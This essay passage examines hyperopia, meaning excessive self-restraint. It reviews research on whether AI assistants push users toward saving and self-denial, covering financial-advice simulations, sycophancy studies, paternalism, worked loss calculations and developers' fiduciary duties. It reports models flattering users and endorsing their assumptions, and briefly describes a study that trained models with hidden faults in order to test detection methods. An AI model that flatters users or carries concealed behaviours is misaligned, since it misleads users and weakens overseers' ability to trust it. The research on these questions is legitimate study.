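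In research Helgeson and Fritz published in the 1990s, people who scored higher on unmitigated communion tended to be more distressed and to take worse care of their own health. Ordinary communion was not linked to distress in the same way. Helgeson and Fritz think that people high in unmitigated communion depend on others for their sense of worth and take on other people's problems as their own. The most hyperopic students in Hietanen's Finnish survey had similarly fragile self-esteem. But the unmitigated communion questionnaire includes items about worrying over others' problems, so it may partly measure distress itself. Unhappiness may also lead people to try to feel needed.

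More recent research suggests that moral people are, on average, happier than others. In a 2025 article, the psychologist Jessie Sun and colleagues assessed people's morality by asking those who knew them rather than the people themselves. In the first study, close friends and relatives rated American students. In the second, of 711 Chinese employees, co-workers rated one another. In the third, Americans nominated the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew, and 281 of those nominated reported on their own well-being. In general, people with better moral reputations were happier and found more meaning in life. How much the raters liked them did not explain most of the results.

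The third study is the most relevant to saints, because the researchers looked for extremes. But the most moral person someone knows is probably an honest and kind colleague who still makes time for leisure. The studies measured traits such as compassion, honesty and fairness, which need not involve much sacrifice. The studies also cannot show that being good makes people happy, since it may be easier to be kind when life is going well. As with the surveys of self-control, the average could be good even if a minority give up too much.

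That minority may include some campaigners. For a 2015 article on burnout, Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists, some of whom described a culture of selflessness that discouraged them from looking after themselves. That pressure resembles indulgence guilt, with the added thought that other people are suffering while one rests. So few interviews cannot show how common burnout is, or whether the activists would have been happier in another job. Low pay and hostile opponents can also exhaust activists, including those who don't aspire to be saints.

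Scrupulosity, which clinicians often treat as a form of OCD, can look like extreme virtue to others. Someone with the condition may repeatedly confess the same trivial fault, or go back along a road to check that they have not hit a cyclist. They suffer a great deal and usually help nobody, so their distress is weak evidence of what people lose by actually doing good.

The findings are consistent with each other if caring about others is usually good for people and neglecting themselves usually isn't. Helgeson and Fritz's work supports this most directly, but no study has followed people who chose to live like Farmer and compared them with similar people who did not.

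### Excessive duty and excessive prudence

A person can miss a concert to work for their own future or to help someone else. They give up the same evening either way, but different people benefit. Suppose again that the concert is worth 12 to them and working is worth only 10. Working is then a mistake, because nobody else gains from it.

Now suppose they visit a lonely neighbour instead of going to the concert, and the visit is worth 4 to them and 15 to the neighbour. They are 8 worse off, but the two people together are 7 better off (19 compared with 12). Calling this hyperopia would make every real sacrifice an error. A friend could reasonably point out what they give up by visiting, but could not show that visiting is wrong by counting only one person's gains and losses.

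If the neighbour would rather have watched television, and the visit was worth only 1 to them, the total falls to 5. The visitor has then given up the concert for very little, and is mistaken even by an impartialist's standard. Excessive duty often involves misjudging what others need, as the man did when he gave his mother money instead of his time.

Excessive prudence is harder to check than excessive help to others, because the person it is meant to benefit does not exist yet. A 40-year-old can ask a neighbour, a patient or a daughter whether more help would be welcome, but cannot ask their 70-year-old self about another year of overtime. People who depend on someone's help may still hesitate to say they want less.

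Excessive virtue and excessive self-control can be hard to tell apart. A parent who works every weekend "for the children" may be saving far more than the children will need, and may find this easier to defend than saving as much for themselves. If the children would rather have the weekends, the parent loses time with them and the children gain little from the money.

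## Whether AI assistants side with the long-run planner

A parent who works every weekend "for the children" might ask an AI assistant to help fit in more overtime. The assistant could draw up a schedule or ask whether the children would rather have the parent at home. Assistants that always drew up the schedule would encourage more self-denial in people who already deny themselves too much. Researchers have found that assistants' advice about money tends to favour the future. There is less evidence on other subjects, and some of it suggests the opposite.

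### What developers and researchers ask for

Most AI assistants are large language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Developers then have people compare the models' answers and train the models to give more of the kind people prefer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) object that this training rewards whatever satisfies people at the time. They want developers to train models for people's long-term well-being. They argue that an assistant may comfort lonely people today but leave them less able to put up with the demands of real friends. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded.

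Denton and colleagues describe human preferences as "often biased toward immediate satisfaction" and do not discuss people who give the present too little weight. They come closest when they warn that faster work may raise expectations of how much people should do, and so lead to burnout. They also warn against paternalism, saying developers should not replace what users want with a single fixed idea of their long-term welfare.

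Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose more specifically that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it. The paper's examples of short-term error are a child who wants candy, a person scrolling through social media and a smoker. It does not mention people who restrain themselves too much.

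One proposal is to contact users days or weeks after a conversation with an AI assistant to measure outcomes such as regret, and eventually to use the results in training. But if regret over restraint comes years later, as Kivetz and Keinan's small studies suggest, a follow-up after a week would tend to pick up guilt about taking a holiday and miss regret about never taking one. A model trained on such answers might learn to recommend too much restraint.

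In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, which they take to include health, close relationships and a sense of purpose. They contrast what they call consented guidance, in which people choose to let a system help them act on their own deeper aims, with a system whose makers choose the goals. Consented guidance could help a tightwad whose goal is to spend more. It would not help the man with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder who sincerely wants to rewrite his report a fourth time, because his goal itself is mistaken.

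Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written account of how it wants them to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as having it write code they don't want to learn to write. Its passage on well-being warns about technology that serves short-term interests while harming long-term ones, but not about the reverse. Still, flourishing is broad enough to include a day off. In one example, a user will lose their job unless they fix some code, and Claude might consider whether to address the user's stress as well.

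OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them "with an agenda". A model that met this standard would not side with either the long-run planner or the desire for immediate pleasure.

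### Advice on saving and spending

These documents set out intentions, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to them. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied what models recommend about money by simulating people who followed an assistant's advice throughout their lives. They cite surveys in which around half of American and British adults said they used AI for financial guidance.

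The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI adviser in their own words, describing their finances and asking how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. After checks, 952 sets of messages remained. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. In each simulated year, a person could get a pay rise, lose their job or see share prices fall. The researchers took the messages of a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, changed the figures to match the simulated person's, and sent them to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, which determined how much the person had the next year.

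People who followed the advice became careful savers. Almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million. In reality, more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, so many of them would probably benefit from saving more.

Choukhmane and colleagues then asked how patient someone would have to be to choose to save this much. They used a life-cycle model, which calculates how a person should spread spending over a lifetime given the risks they face. They adjusted the person's patience and dislike of risk until the model's savings and investments matched those produced by the advice as closely as possible. They represented patience by the yearly discount factor δ. If δ is above 1, a pleasure counts for more the later it comes.

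| Wording of the request | Model giving advice | Implied δ | Weight of a pleasure 30 years away (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own words | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| People's own words | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 2.6 |
| People's own words | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| Structured by researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 0.7 |

By this measure, GPT-5.2's usual advice implies that a pleasure at age 60 is worth 2.7 times the same pleasure at age 30. Someone this patient would plan from the start to have less pleasure in their younger years, rather than plan pleasures and back out on the day.

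The advice was also cautious about spending savings. Over 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4% of a person's savings or less. Patience cannot explain this, because even the very patient person in the fitted model almost always withdrew more. People who save for retirement should spend the money once they retire, but medical bills and the wish to leave an inheritance are good reasons to hold on to savings, and the life-cycle model leaves them out. Retired American couples also seem to spend only about 2% of their savings a year, so advice to withdraw 4% could lead some of them to spend more.

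Job loss is a clearer case. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 told them to cut their spending by a similar proportion. In the life-cycle model, people hardly cut their spending because they drew on their savings. GPT-5.2 often recommended an emergency fund but then advised people to use little of it in an emergency.

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the high savings targets may be a form of paternalism. If people usually save only three quarters of what they are told to, an adviser who wants them to save 15% of their pay has to recommend 20%. The researchers did not test this explanation. The models may instead be repeating rules of thumb, since 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and the withdrawals resemble the popular 4% rule. Whether the advice is a mistake depends partly on who receives it and how closely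 they follow it.

The lean also depends on how people ask. For the structured request in the table, the researchers listed each person's circumstances and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Its advice then implied ordinary patience, and it recommended smaller cuts after a job loss. GPT-5.2 can give less cautious advice, but few people would know to ask this way. It did respond to some details that people mentioned in their own words, such as financial hardship, for which it recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower.

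One respondent, aged 25, sounds like a tightwad. They wanted to go out more but wrote that they "actually struggle to justify spending". The researchers adapted the message for a simulated 26-year-old with $62,223 a year after tax. GPT-5.2 told this person to automate their saving and also to put $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. The person had asked for help with spending, and GPT-5.2 did not push them towards more restraint.

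The second model, however, recorded savings of $17,845 for the year, or 29% of after-tax pay. It apparently counted fun money as savings, since the total included $5,400, exactly 12 payments of $450, the midpoint of the suggested range for fun money. Such mistakes could exaggerate the lean toward saving, but they probably do not account for it, because lifetime spending was very similar when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for dollar amounts directly.

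### Growth, connection and self-discipline

Outside finance, researchers have less to compare the advice with. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. They had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. They then grouped these values into the four families of growth, achievement, security and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each had to choose one option in every dilemma. For each family, the researchers calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three, and averaged the results.

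Connection came last for all three models, which might worry someone who keeps missing their friends' weddings for work. But the models also chose growth over security more often than not, and a cautious planner usually wants security. Growth in this study includes novelty and independence, so choosing it might mean leaving a safe job to travel.

The comparison between achievement and connection is closer to the usual conflict in hyperopia. DeepSeek's model significantly favoured achievement in all four forums, Gemini in three and GPT-4o in two. Even here, rejecting connection is not always a sacrifice, because some people writing about a friendship may have had good reason to end it. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with human ones, so a typical human adviser might value connection just as little.

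In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) selected 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum for people who want more self-discipline. They had 161 people with jobs such as teaching, coaching and counselling compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two popular replies from forum users. The raters didn't know who had written which reply. They preferred the models' replies, and by a wider margin when they considered the benefit over several months.

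The models therefore seem to serve the planner well when the planner asks for help, although nobody in the study followed the advice. Kumar and colleagues took the wish for discipline as given and did not measure how often a reply suggested that someone was already working hard enough. A hyperopic person could post on the same forum, and advice that helped them work even harder might have scored well.

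The coaching role that Anderson and colleagues propose might attract few users. When Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students which kind of chatbot they would choose for advice on personal well-being, only a minority preferred a coach to a friendly companion or an ordinary assistant.

### Flattery and quick answers

Much of the evidence that assistants serve users' immediate wants concerns sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight models, all now old, with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The models offered uncritical reassurance in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the assumptions behind a question in 90%, compared with 60%.

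In a second test, Cheng and colleagues used posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 42% of these cases. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng and colleagues also found that the data developers use to teach models what people prefer tends to reward sycophantic answers.

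Sycophancy can also favour self-control over indulgence. A model that accepts a user's assumptions will help someone who wants an excuse to skip work, but it will also help someone who asks how to stop wasting their Sundays, even though that person may need to hear that a free Sunday is not a waste. People often consult an assistant when they are making plans, so the long-run planner may do much of the asking, and an assistant that flatters the user will then side with the planner.

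Similarly, training an AI assistant on people's immediate approval may not make it advise them to enjoy the present. People who compare answers do not have to follow the advice in them, and advice to save a fifth of one's pay sounds responsible. Such training could so encourage both flattery and cautious financial advice, though none of these studies tested that.

The way assistants help can also favor short-term results over long-term ones. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found in randomized trials with 1,222 people that AI improved their results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When they then worked without it, they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu's explanation is that assistants lead people to expect immediate answers, so they get less practice at working through difficulties.

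This matters most to people who need the skill, such as a student who will sit an exam without AI. Someone who only wanted to understand a letter from the bank may be content to ask again next time. The trials also do not suggest that AI help would make hyperopic people more relaxed, because giving up on a maths problem sooner is very different from being able to take a day off.

### The lean by domain

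Researchers have measured a clear tendency to favour the future only for money, in three models from two companies. For well-being in general, they have mostly proposed such a tendency, and whether assistants favoured the present or the future in practice would depend on what developers measured and when. In learning and problem-solving, assistants tend to serve the user's immediate wants by supplying the answer. In personal disputes, they tend to support whoever is asking.

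An AI assistant could serve a person's long-run planner at one time and their short-run doer at another. It might give a student who wants to get through a difficult term a timetable with no free evenings, then write the student's essay the night before it is due. The student would get neither the free evenings nor the practice at writing.

None of these studies tested what assistants tell people who cannot decide whether to take a holiday or turn down overtime, although hyperopia should matter most in such decisions. A study could test this by keeping a person's circumstances the same and changing only what they find difficult. Choukhmane and colleagues did something similar when they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to people's messages, which slightly changed how much GPT-5.2 recommended investing in shares. Researchers could instead add "I always spend more than I mean to"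 or "I can never bring myself to spend". If an assistant gave both people the same savings target, its advice would not account for whether each person tends to spend too much or too little.

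## Correcting in one direction or in both

Advice or design that only pushes people towards restraint is a one-directional correction, while a symmetric correction can push towards restraint or enjoyment, depending on which way the person errs. An assistant that gives a tightwad and a spendthrift the same savings target is probably wrong about at least one of them. However, one-directional correction needs far less information, and its defenders argue that it does little harm to people who did not need it.

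### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, made this argument for government policy. They call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else. A cooling-off period, for example, gives buyers a few days to return a new car. Those who bought it in a burst of excitement can undo the mistake, and those who really wanted it can keep it.

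Suppose a similar rule lets customers cancel holiday bookings. Say 10% of customers book by mistake and gain 10 units each from cancelling, while the other 90% lose 0.5 units each because prices rise slightly. The average gain is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 units, so the rule is worth having even though most customers do not need it.

This calculation leaves out people who err the other way. Someone who has put off a holiday for years may book one on impulse, feel guilty the next morning and cancel. If 5% of customers do this and lose 12 each, the average becomes 1 − 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 12 = −0.025, and the rule does slightly more harm than good.

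The right to opt out protects hyperopic people less well than it protects others. A worker who has calculated that a pension plan does not suit them can leave it, but one who already saves too much will probably stay, because the plan fits what they think they ought to do.

### What an adviser would need to know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) argue that policymakers cannot know enough to correct people's mistakes reliably. They remark in a footnote that "for some reason" advocates of new paternalism ignore hyperopia, and several of their arguments show why it matters.

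One dispute is over which of a person's preferences to respect. When someone makes a patient plan but abandons it when the time comes, policymakers usually treat the plan as the true preference. Rizzo and Whitman reply that a person who always discounted the future as steeply as they do at that moment would be just as consistent as someone who was always patient. They add that the later choice may be better informed, since a dieter who gives in to tiramisu may be weak-willed or may only now see how good it looks.

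They similarly argue that guilt, like excitement, is an intense and temporary feeling. Cooling-off periods are usually justified on the grounds that excitement distorts judgement, but a buyer made to wait until it fades may reconsider the purchase when their guilt is strongest.

Biases can also offset each other. An impatient person may still save too much if they wrongly expect to want as much at 85 as they do now, or if they avoid thinking about death. Evidence of present bias is therefore not enough to show that someone needs to save more. An adviser has to know how all of the person's biases together affect their saving.

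The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has replied that a planner might have more information than the people choosing and might not share their biases. He stresses the word "might" and concedes that planners can have bad incentives and biases of their own (quoted in Rizzo and Whitman, 2021, *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*). The remaining disagreement is largely about how often planners know enough.

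Rizzo and Whitman go too far in suggesting that nothing favours one preference over another. They themselves accept that people reveal a self-control problem when they act to solve it. For instance, a worker who keeps spending his wages on drink may start taking a route home that avoids the bar. An academic who books a non-refundable holiday similarly reveals the opposite problem, excessive self-control.

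Rizzo and Whitman's critique is strongest against uniform policies, such as a tax on potato chips that is too high for some people and too low for others. An assistant that talks to one person for months could learn much more about that person than a tax authority can, but it could still give bad advice. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel in which people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts, even though the gifts came from friends and relatives.

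### Which way the models let people err

Computer scientists who design recommendation systems have tried to separate what people want from what tempts them. They usually build their models on a fixed assumption about which way people err.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user goes through a stream of videos or posts. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. If it does not, the farsighted self decides whether to stay. The impulsive self can therefore make a session longer but never shorter. The model cannot represent someone who stops a film they are enjoying because they feel they should be working.

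Users in this model can still consume too little, but only as a precaution against consuming too much. The farsighted self may avoid the platform altogether if it expects to get stuck there. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people differ in what tempts them, so nuts are a problem for some but not others. They do not consider people who would like to eat more nuts than they allow themselves.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user really gains from it, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest value of

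λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

where λ (lambda) is the weight on enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula, but with a larger λ, because people are supposed to reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. The system then tries to maximize the enrichment people get from what they consume, and temptation counts for nothing.

In principle this model could fit a hyperopic person, since v could be the pull of duty. The problem is its assumption about ratings. Suppose a user chooses a comedy over a documentary but later rates the documentary higher. Under the model, the only possible explanation is that the documentary is more enriching and the comedy more tempting. That may be right for someone who watches too many comedies. But someone who badly needed a laugh might rate the comedy low because they felt guilty about wasting the evening. The system would recommend fewer comedies to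 both.

Researchers can build the same assumption into tests of AI assistants. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models to have hidden faults to test a way of detecting them. One fault was impulsivity, or recommending a quick fix that does long-term harm. Their grading rules define the long-term option as the aligned answer and treat "you deserve it" as a sign of the fault. These rules suit their experiment, in which the quick fix is harmful. A developer who used them to train an assistant for everyone would penalize it for giving good advice to a tightwad.

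### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of an assistant's users indulge 2 units too much and 40% indulge 2 units too little. A unit might be one evening out per month. Let each user's loss be the square of their error, so that an error of 4 units is four times as bad as an error of 2 units.

If the assistant pushes nobody, each user's loss is 2² = 4. If it pushes everyone 2 units towards restraint, the 60% end up where they should be, but the other 40% are now 4 units out and lose 4² = 16 each. The average loss rises to 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, even though the push helps most users.

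If everyone gets the same push, the best one is only 0.4 units towards restraint. The average loss is then 0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4² = 3.84, barely better than with no push.

Now suppose the assistant guesses which way each user errs and pushes them 2 units the other way. The loss is 0 for users it guesses correctly and 16 for the rest, so if it is right with probability q, the average loss is 16 × (1 − q). This is below 4, the loss without a push, only if q is above 0.75. A correct push lowers the loss by 4 and a wrong one raises it by 12, so the assistant has to be right more than three times as often as it is wrong.

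Over-indulgence may also do more harm than excessive restraint. Suppose it does w times as much harm for an error of the same size. The harm from doing nothing is then 0.6 × 4 × w + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4w + 1.6, while the harm from pushing everyone 2 units towards restraint is still 6.4. The push is better when w is above 2.

| Policy | Loss if both errors count equally | Loss if over-indulgence counts three times as much |
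|---|---|---|
| No push | 4.00 | 8.80 |
| Everyone 2 units towards restraint | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Best uniform push | 3.84 | 5.24 |
| 2 units in supposed direction, 70% right | 4.80 | 10.56 |
| 2 units in supposed direction, 90% right | 1.60 | 3.52 |

In the last column, one-directional correction does better unless the assistant is good at telling people apart. It would have to classify them correctly about 85% of the time to beat the best uniform push.

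These results depend on squaring the errors. If each user's loss were the size of their error, the average loss would be 2 with no push and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 with a push for everyone, so pushing would be better. Squaring makes sense when each further step does more harm than the last, as when someone who already sees few friends gives up the remaining ones.

The share of people who err in each direction also matters, and it may not favour restraint. In the survey by Rick and colleagues, tightwads outnumbered spendthrifts by 24% to 15%, though the respondents were not representative. If an assistant's users were similar, with errors of 2 units as before, pushing everyone towards restraint would raise the average loss from 1.56 to 6.24.

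The example also assumes that people move as far as the assistant pushes them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants found the chatbot more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. If advice changes little, both its benefits and its harms are small. But a single conversation about a donation may be a poor guide to months of advice about work and money. An assistant that sets up automatic transfers also does not have to persuade anyone each month.

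People may also differ in how much they respond to a push. Rizzo and Whitman cite evidence that moderate drinkers respond more to the price of alcohol than heavy drinkers do. If over-indulgent users moved only 1 unit in response to the 2-unit push and restrained users moved the full 2, the average loss would rise from 6.4 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 16 = 7.0.

### The case for pushing only towards restraint

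The best argument for one-directional correction is that some indulgences do severe and lasting damage. A gambler can lose a house in a few months, and an unpaid credit card debt at 20% a year doubles in about four years. But someone who misses a holiday can often take one next year. In the example, w might therefore be far above 2.

People also ask for help with restraint. In an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, participants could activate limits on their phone use that were hard to override. As *Recommended Selves* (2026) recounts, the researchers found what they called "clear evidence that people have self-control problems".

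Shops, airlines and casinos already spend heavily on telling people they deserve a treat. If developers allow assistants to encourage indulgence, sellers will try to influence when the assistants do so, and tightwads with savings would be an attractive market. An advertiser could present almost any purchase as a cure for hyperopia. A simple rule against encouraging indulgence would be easier to enforce than one that depends on a judgement about each user.

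These are good reasons to be strict about gambling, addictive drugs and expensive debt, but weaker reasons to be strict about dinners and days off, because a high w for gambling does not imply a high w for everything pleasant. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a ban could be the best policy for cigarettes but not for potato chips. A developer could therefore limit one-directional correction to a short list of severe harms and judge other cases individually.

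Deciding what belongs on the list would still be difficult. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein says that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that very strong evidence might justify mandates and bans. The examples include seatbelts, trans fats and saving for retirement. Seatbelts are an easy case, because hardly anyone would be better off without one. Retirement saving is harder, since people can save too much or start too early.

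Restraint can do irreversible harm as well. Parents who wait for work to quiet down can miss their child's early years, and someone who keeps postponing a visit to an old friend may find that the friend dies first. In anorexia, restraint in eating can kill. An assistant that always sided with restraint would be most dangerous to the people who already restrain themselves the most.

Businesses can profit from restraint too. A fund manager who charges a percentage of savings earns more when clients save more. An employer that gives its staff an assistant may gain when the assistant helps them fit in overtime, and a diet company may gain when customers never feel thin enough. Forbidding an assistant to recommend treats would not remove these incentives.

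### What a symmetric assistant would ask

An assistant can apply a symmetric rule and still correct people in one direction more often than the other. If nine in ten of the people who ask about money are spending too much, it will mostly recommend spending less. To be symmetric, it only has to be able to conclude that the tenth should spend more.

It would first need to know whether the person can afford the pleasure and whether anyone else is relying on the money or time. Someone who turns down a trip because the rent is due is not a tightwad. Once those points are clear, a few questions could help to distinguish thrift from tightness:

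| Question | Answer suggesting thrift | Answer suggesting tightness |
|---|---|---|
| How much would be enough? | A sum that stays the same | A sum that rises whenever savings get near it |
| Would you go if the trip were already paid for? | "Not really, I like being at home" | "Yes, straight away" |
| How did you feel after cancelling the last one? | Relieved, and still content months later | Relieved at first, then sorry |
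| Do you enjoy saving? | Yes | Not much, but spending feels worse |

No single answer is enough to judge by. A rising target may reflect a new baby or a frightening diagnosis, and a person may regret cancelling a trip even though they were right to cancel it. The questions are also untested, so nobody knows whether an assistant using them would be right more than 75% of the time.

Rizzo and Whitman point out that someone can say "I want to save more" or "I should go out more" without being willing to give anything up for it. They suggest offering people a wider range of ways to control themselves and seeing which ones they choose. An assistant could apply this in both directions. It might offer a user who is unsure about money an automatic transfer into savings and another into a holiday fund. A user who chooses the holiday fund and leaves it alone has given better evidence of what they want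 than one who only complains about never going away.

The assistant should also ask about each part of life separately. The same person may buy too many clothes and never take an afternoon off, so a single label such as "impulsive" or "overcontrolled" would lead to bad advice about either spending or rest.

### When to say nothing

An assistant that does not know whether someone exercises too much self-control or too little can leave them alone. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) treats silence as one of an assistant's options, alongside informing, reminding and challenging people. It warns that too little intervention can leave people unsupported, while too much can be intrusive or make them dependent.

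Silence is most useful when an assistant knows some users much better than others. Suppose it guesses correctly for 95% of users who have told it a lot about themselves and 55% of those who have told it little. If the two groups are the same size, it is right 75% of the time overall. In the worked example, pushing every user in the direction it guessed would then give an average loss of 4, the same as silence. If it advised only the users it knew well and stayed silent with the rest, the average loss would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.4.

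A gentler push also helps. An assistant that is right 70% of the time does harm if it pushes by 2 units, but a push of 0.8 units lowers the average loss to 0.7 × 1.2² + 0.3 × 2.8² = 3.36. For example, the assistant might suggest one free Saturday instead of a month's leave.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two rules for when a system should recommend an outing. The first allows a recommendation only if the person is likely enough to be better off after travel costs. The second allows one only if the person's expected regret, compared with their best alternative, is small enough. Otherwise the system makes no recommendation or suggests something safer, such as a nearby café. Neither rule assumes that people go out too much or too little.

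The rules can disagree when a likely gain comes with a small chance of serious harm. Suppose a weekend in a casino town has a 70% chance of leaving someone 5 units better off than staying at home and a 30% chance of leaving them 20 units worse off. A rule that requires a 60% chance of benefit would allow the trip, even though it leaves them 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 units worse off on average. The expected regret is 0.3 × 20 = 6 if they go and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 if they stay, so a rule based on regret can reject the trip. A symmetric assistant would need a rule like the second one, because it should encourage treats while accounting for how badly a few of them can go.

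In these rules, regret means the calculated difference between two outcomes, not the feeling people have years later, which is reliable only under certain conditions.

Users may react differently when an assistant withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that an adviser that sometimes withheld advice reduced the mental burden on people who saw themselves as experts, but not on others. A confident investor may welcome an assistant that withholds advice, while someone who asked for help because they were confused may need it to explain what it would have to know before advising them.

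### Users who approve of their own restraint

Asking users what they want and helping them get it works well for tightwads who wish they could spend more, but it fails for the man with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder who sincerely wants to rewrite his report a fourth time and miss his daughter's play. In the worked example, this approach amounts to guessing each person's error from their own account of it, so q is the share of users who know which way they err.

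Agreeing with him could make matters worse. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) points out that when a model adopts whatever position a user arrives with, it amplifies that position without testing it. The user leaves more confident but has heard nothing new. The paper also warns of the opposite failure, in which the model's opinion displaces the user's.

An assistant can avoid both by proposing a test the user can judge for himself. For example, he could send the third draft to one colleague and go to the play if the colleague finds nothing important wrong. If he refuses after hearing the reason, the assistant should usually let him decide, because it may be wrong about him.

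An assistant should stop deferring to the user sooner when restraint is physically dangerous. If a user who seems severely underweight asks for a stricter diet, the assistant should refuse, however calmly the user explains their reasons, and urge them to see a doctor.

Letting users switch such challenges on or off helps only those who suspect they need them. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode for long-term well-being but admit that it would still be somewhat paternalistic. Someone proud of never resting may leave the mode off, or turn it on hoping to rest even less.

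### Duties of loyalty

An assistant that corrects in both directions needs some protection from sellers' influence, because a developer paid by airlines would have a reason to overdiagnose hyperopia. One proposal is to treat developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has power over another person's interests and must put those interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies the idea to conversational assistants and notes that fiduciaries who break their duties can face large financial penalties.

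Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers take on such duties when they design an assistant that appears to act for its users and invites them to rely on it over time. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify. Lange derives four duties:

- Loyalty means not putting the developer's interests, or anyone else's, above the user's.
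- Care means making competent decisions and finding out what they require.
- Good faith means changing the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect of it.
- Candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves.

Loyalty is the duty most relevant to the seller's interest. A trustee breaks it by investing a client's money in a venture that the trustee also profits from, even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, a developer that earns a commission on holidays should not let the commission influence which users the assistant tells to take one, even if many of them do need a holiday. The same duty applies to a developer that earns fees on savings and trains its assistant to recommend more saving.

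According to Lange, a developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralize it, for instance by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and by submitting training methods to independent review. If that fails, the conflicted activity has to stop. Lange thinks neutralizing is harder for AI than for a human financial adviser, whose commission is at least separate from the advice, because developers may train an assistant directly on measures of how long people keep using it.

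Critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries have objected that conflicts of interest are built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duties on such a scale and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange answers partly by limiting the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods, and by offering it as an addition to regulation. Enforcement would still be difficult, because an outsider can see that an assistant recommended a cruise, but not whether the user needed one or whether a cruise line paid for the suggestion. Lange therefore also wants developers to keep records of how they make such decisions.

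Loyalty alone would not ensure that an assistant corrects excessive self-control as well as too little. A developer with no commercial stake could believe that everyone should save more and train its assistant accordingly. The duty of care would require the developer to check that belief, for example by looking for users who reach every savings target and never spend the money. But, as Lange says of monitoring in general, the developer would have to observe its users more closely to find these people, and that would give it more power over its users.
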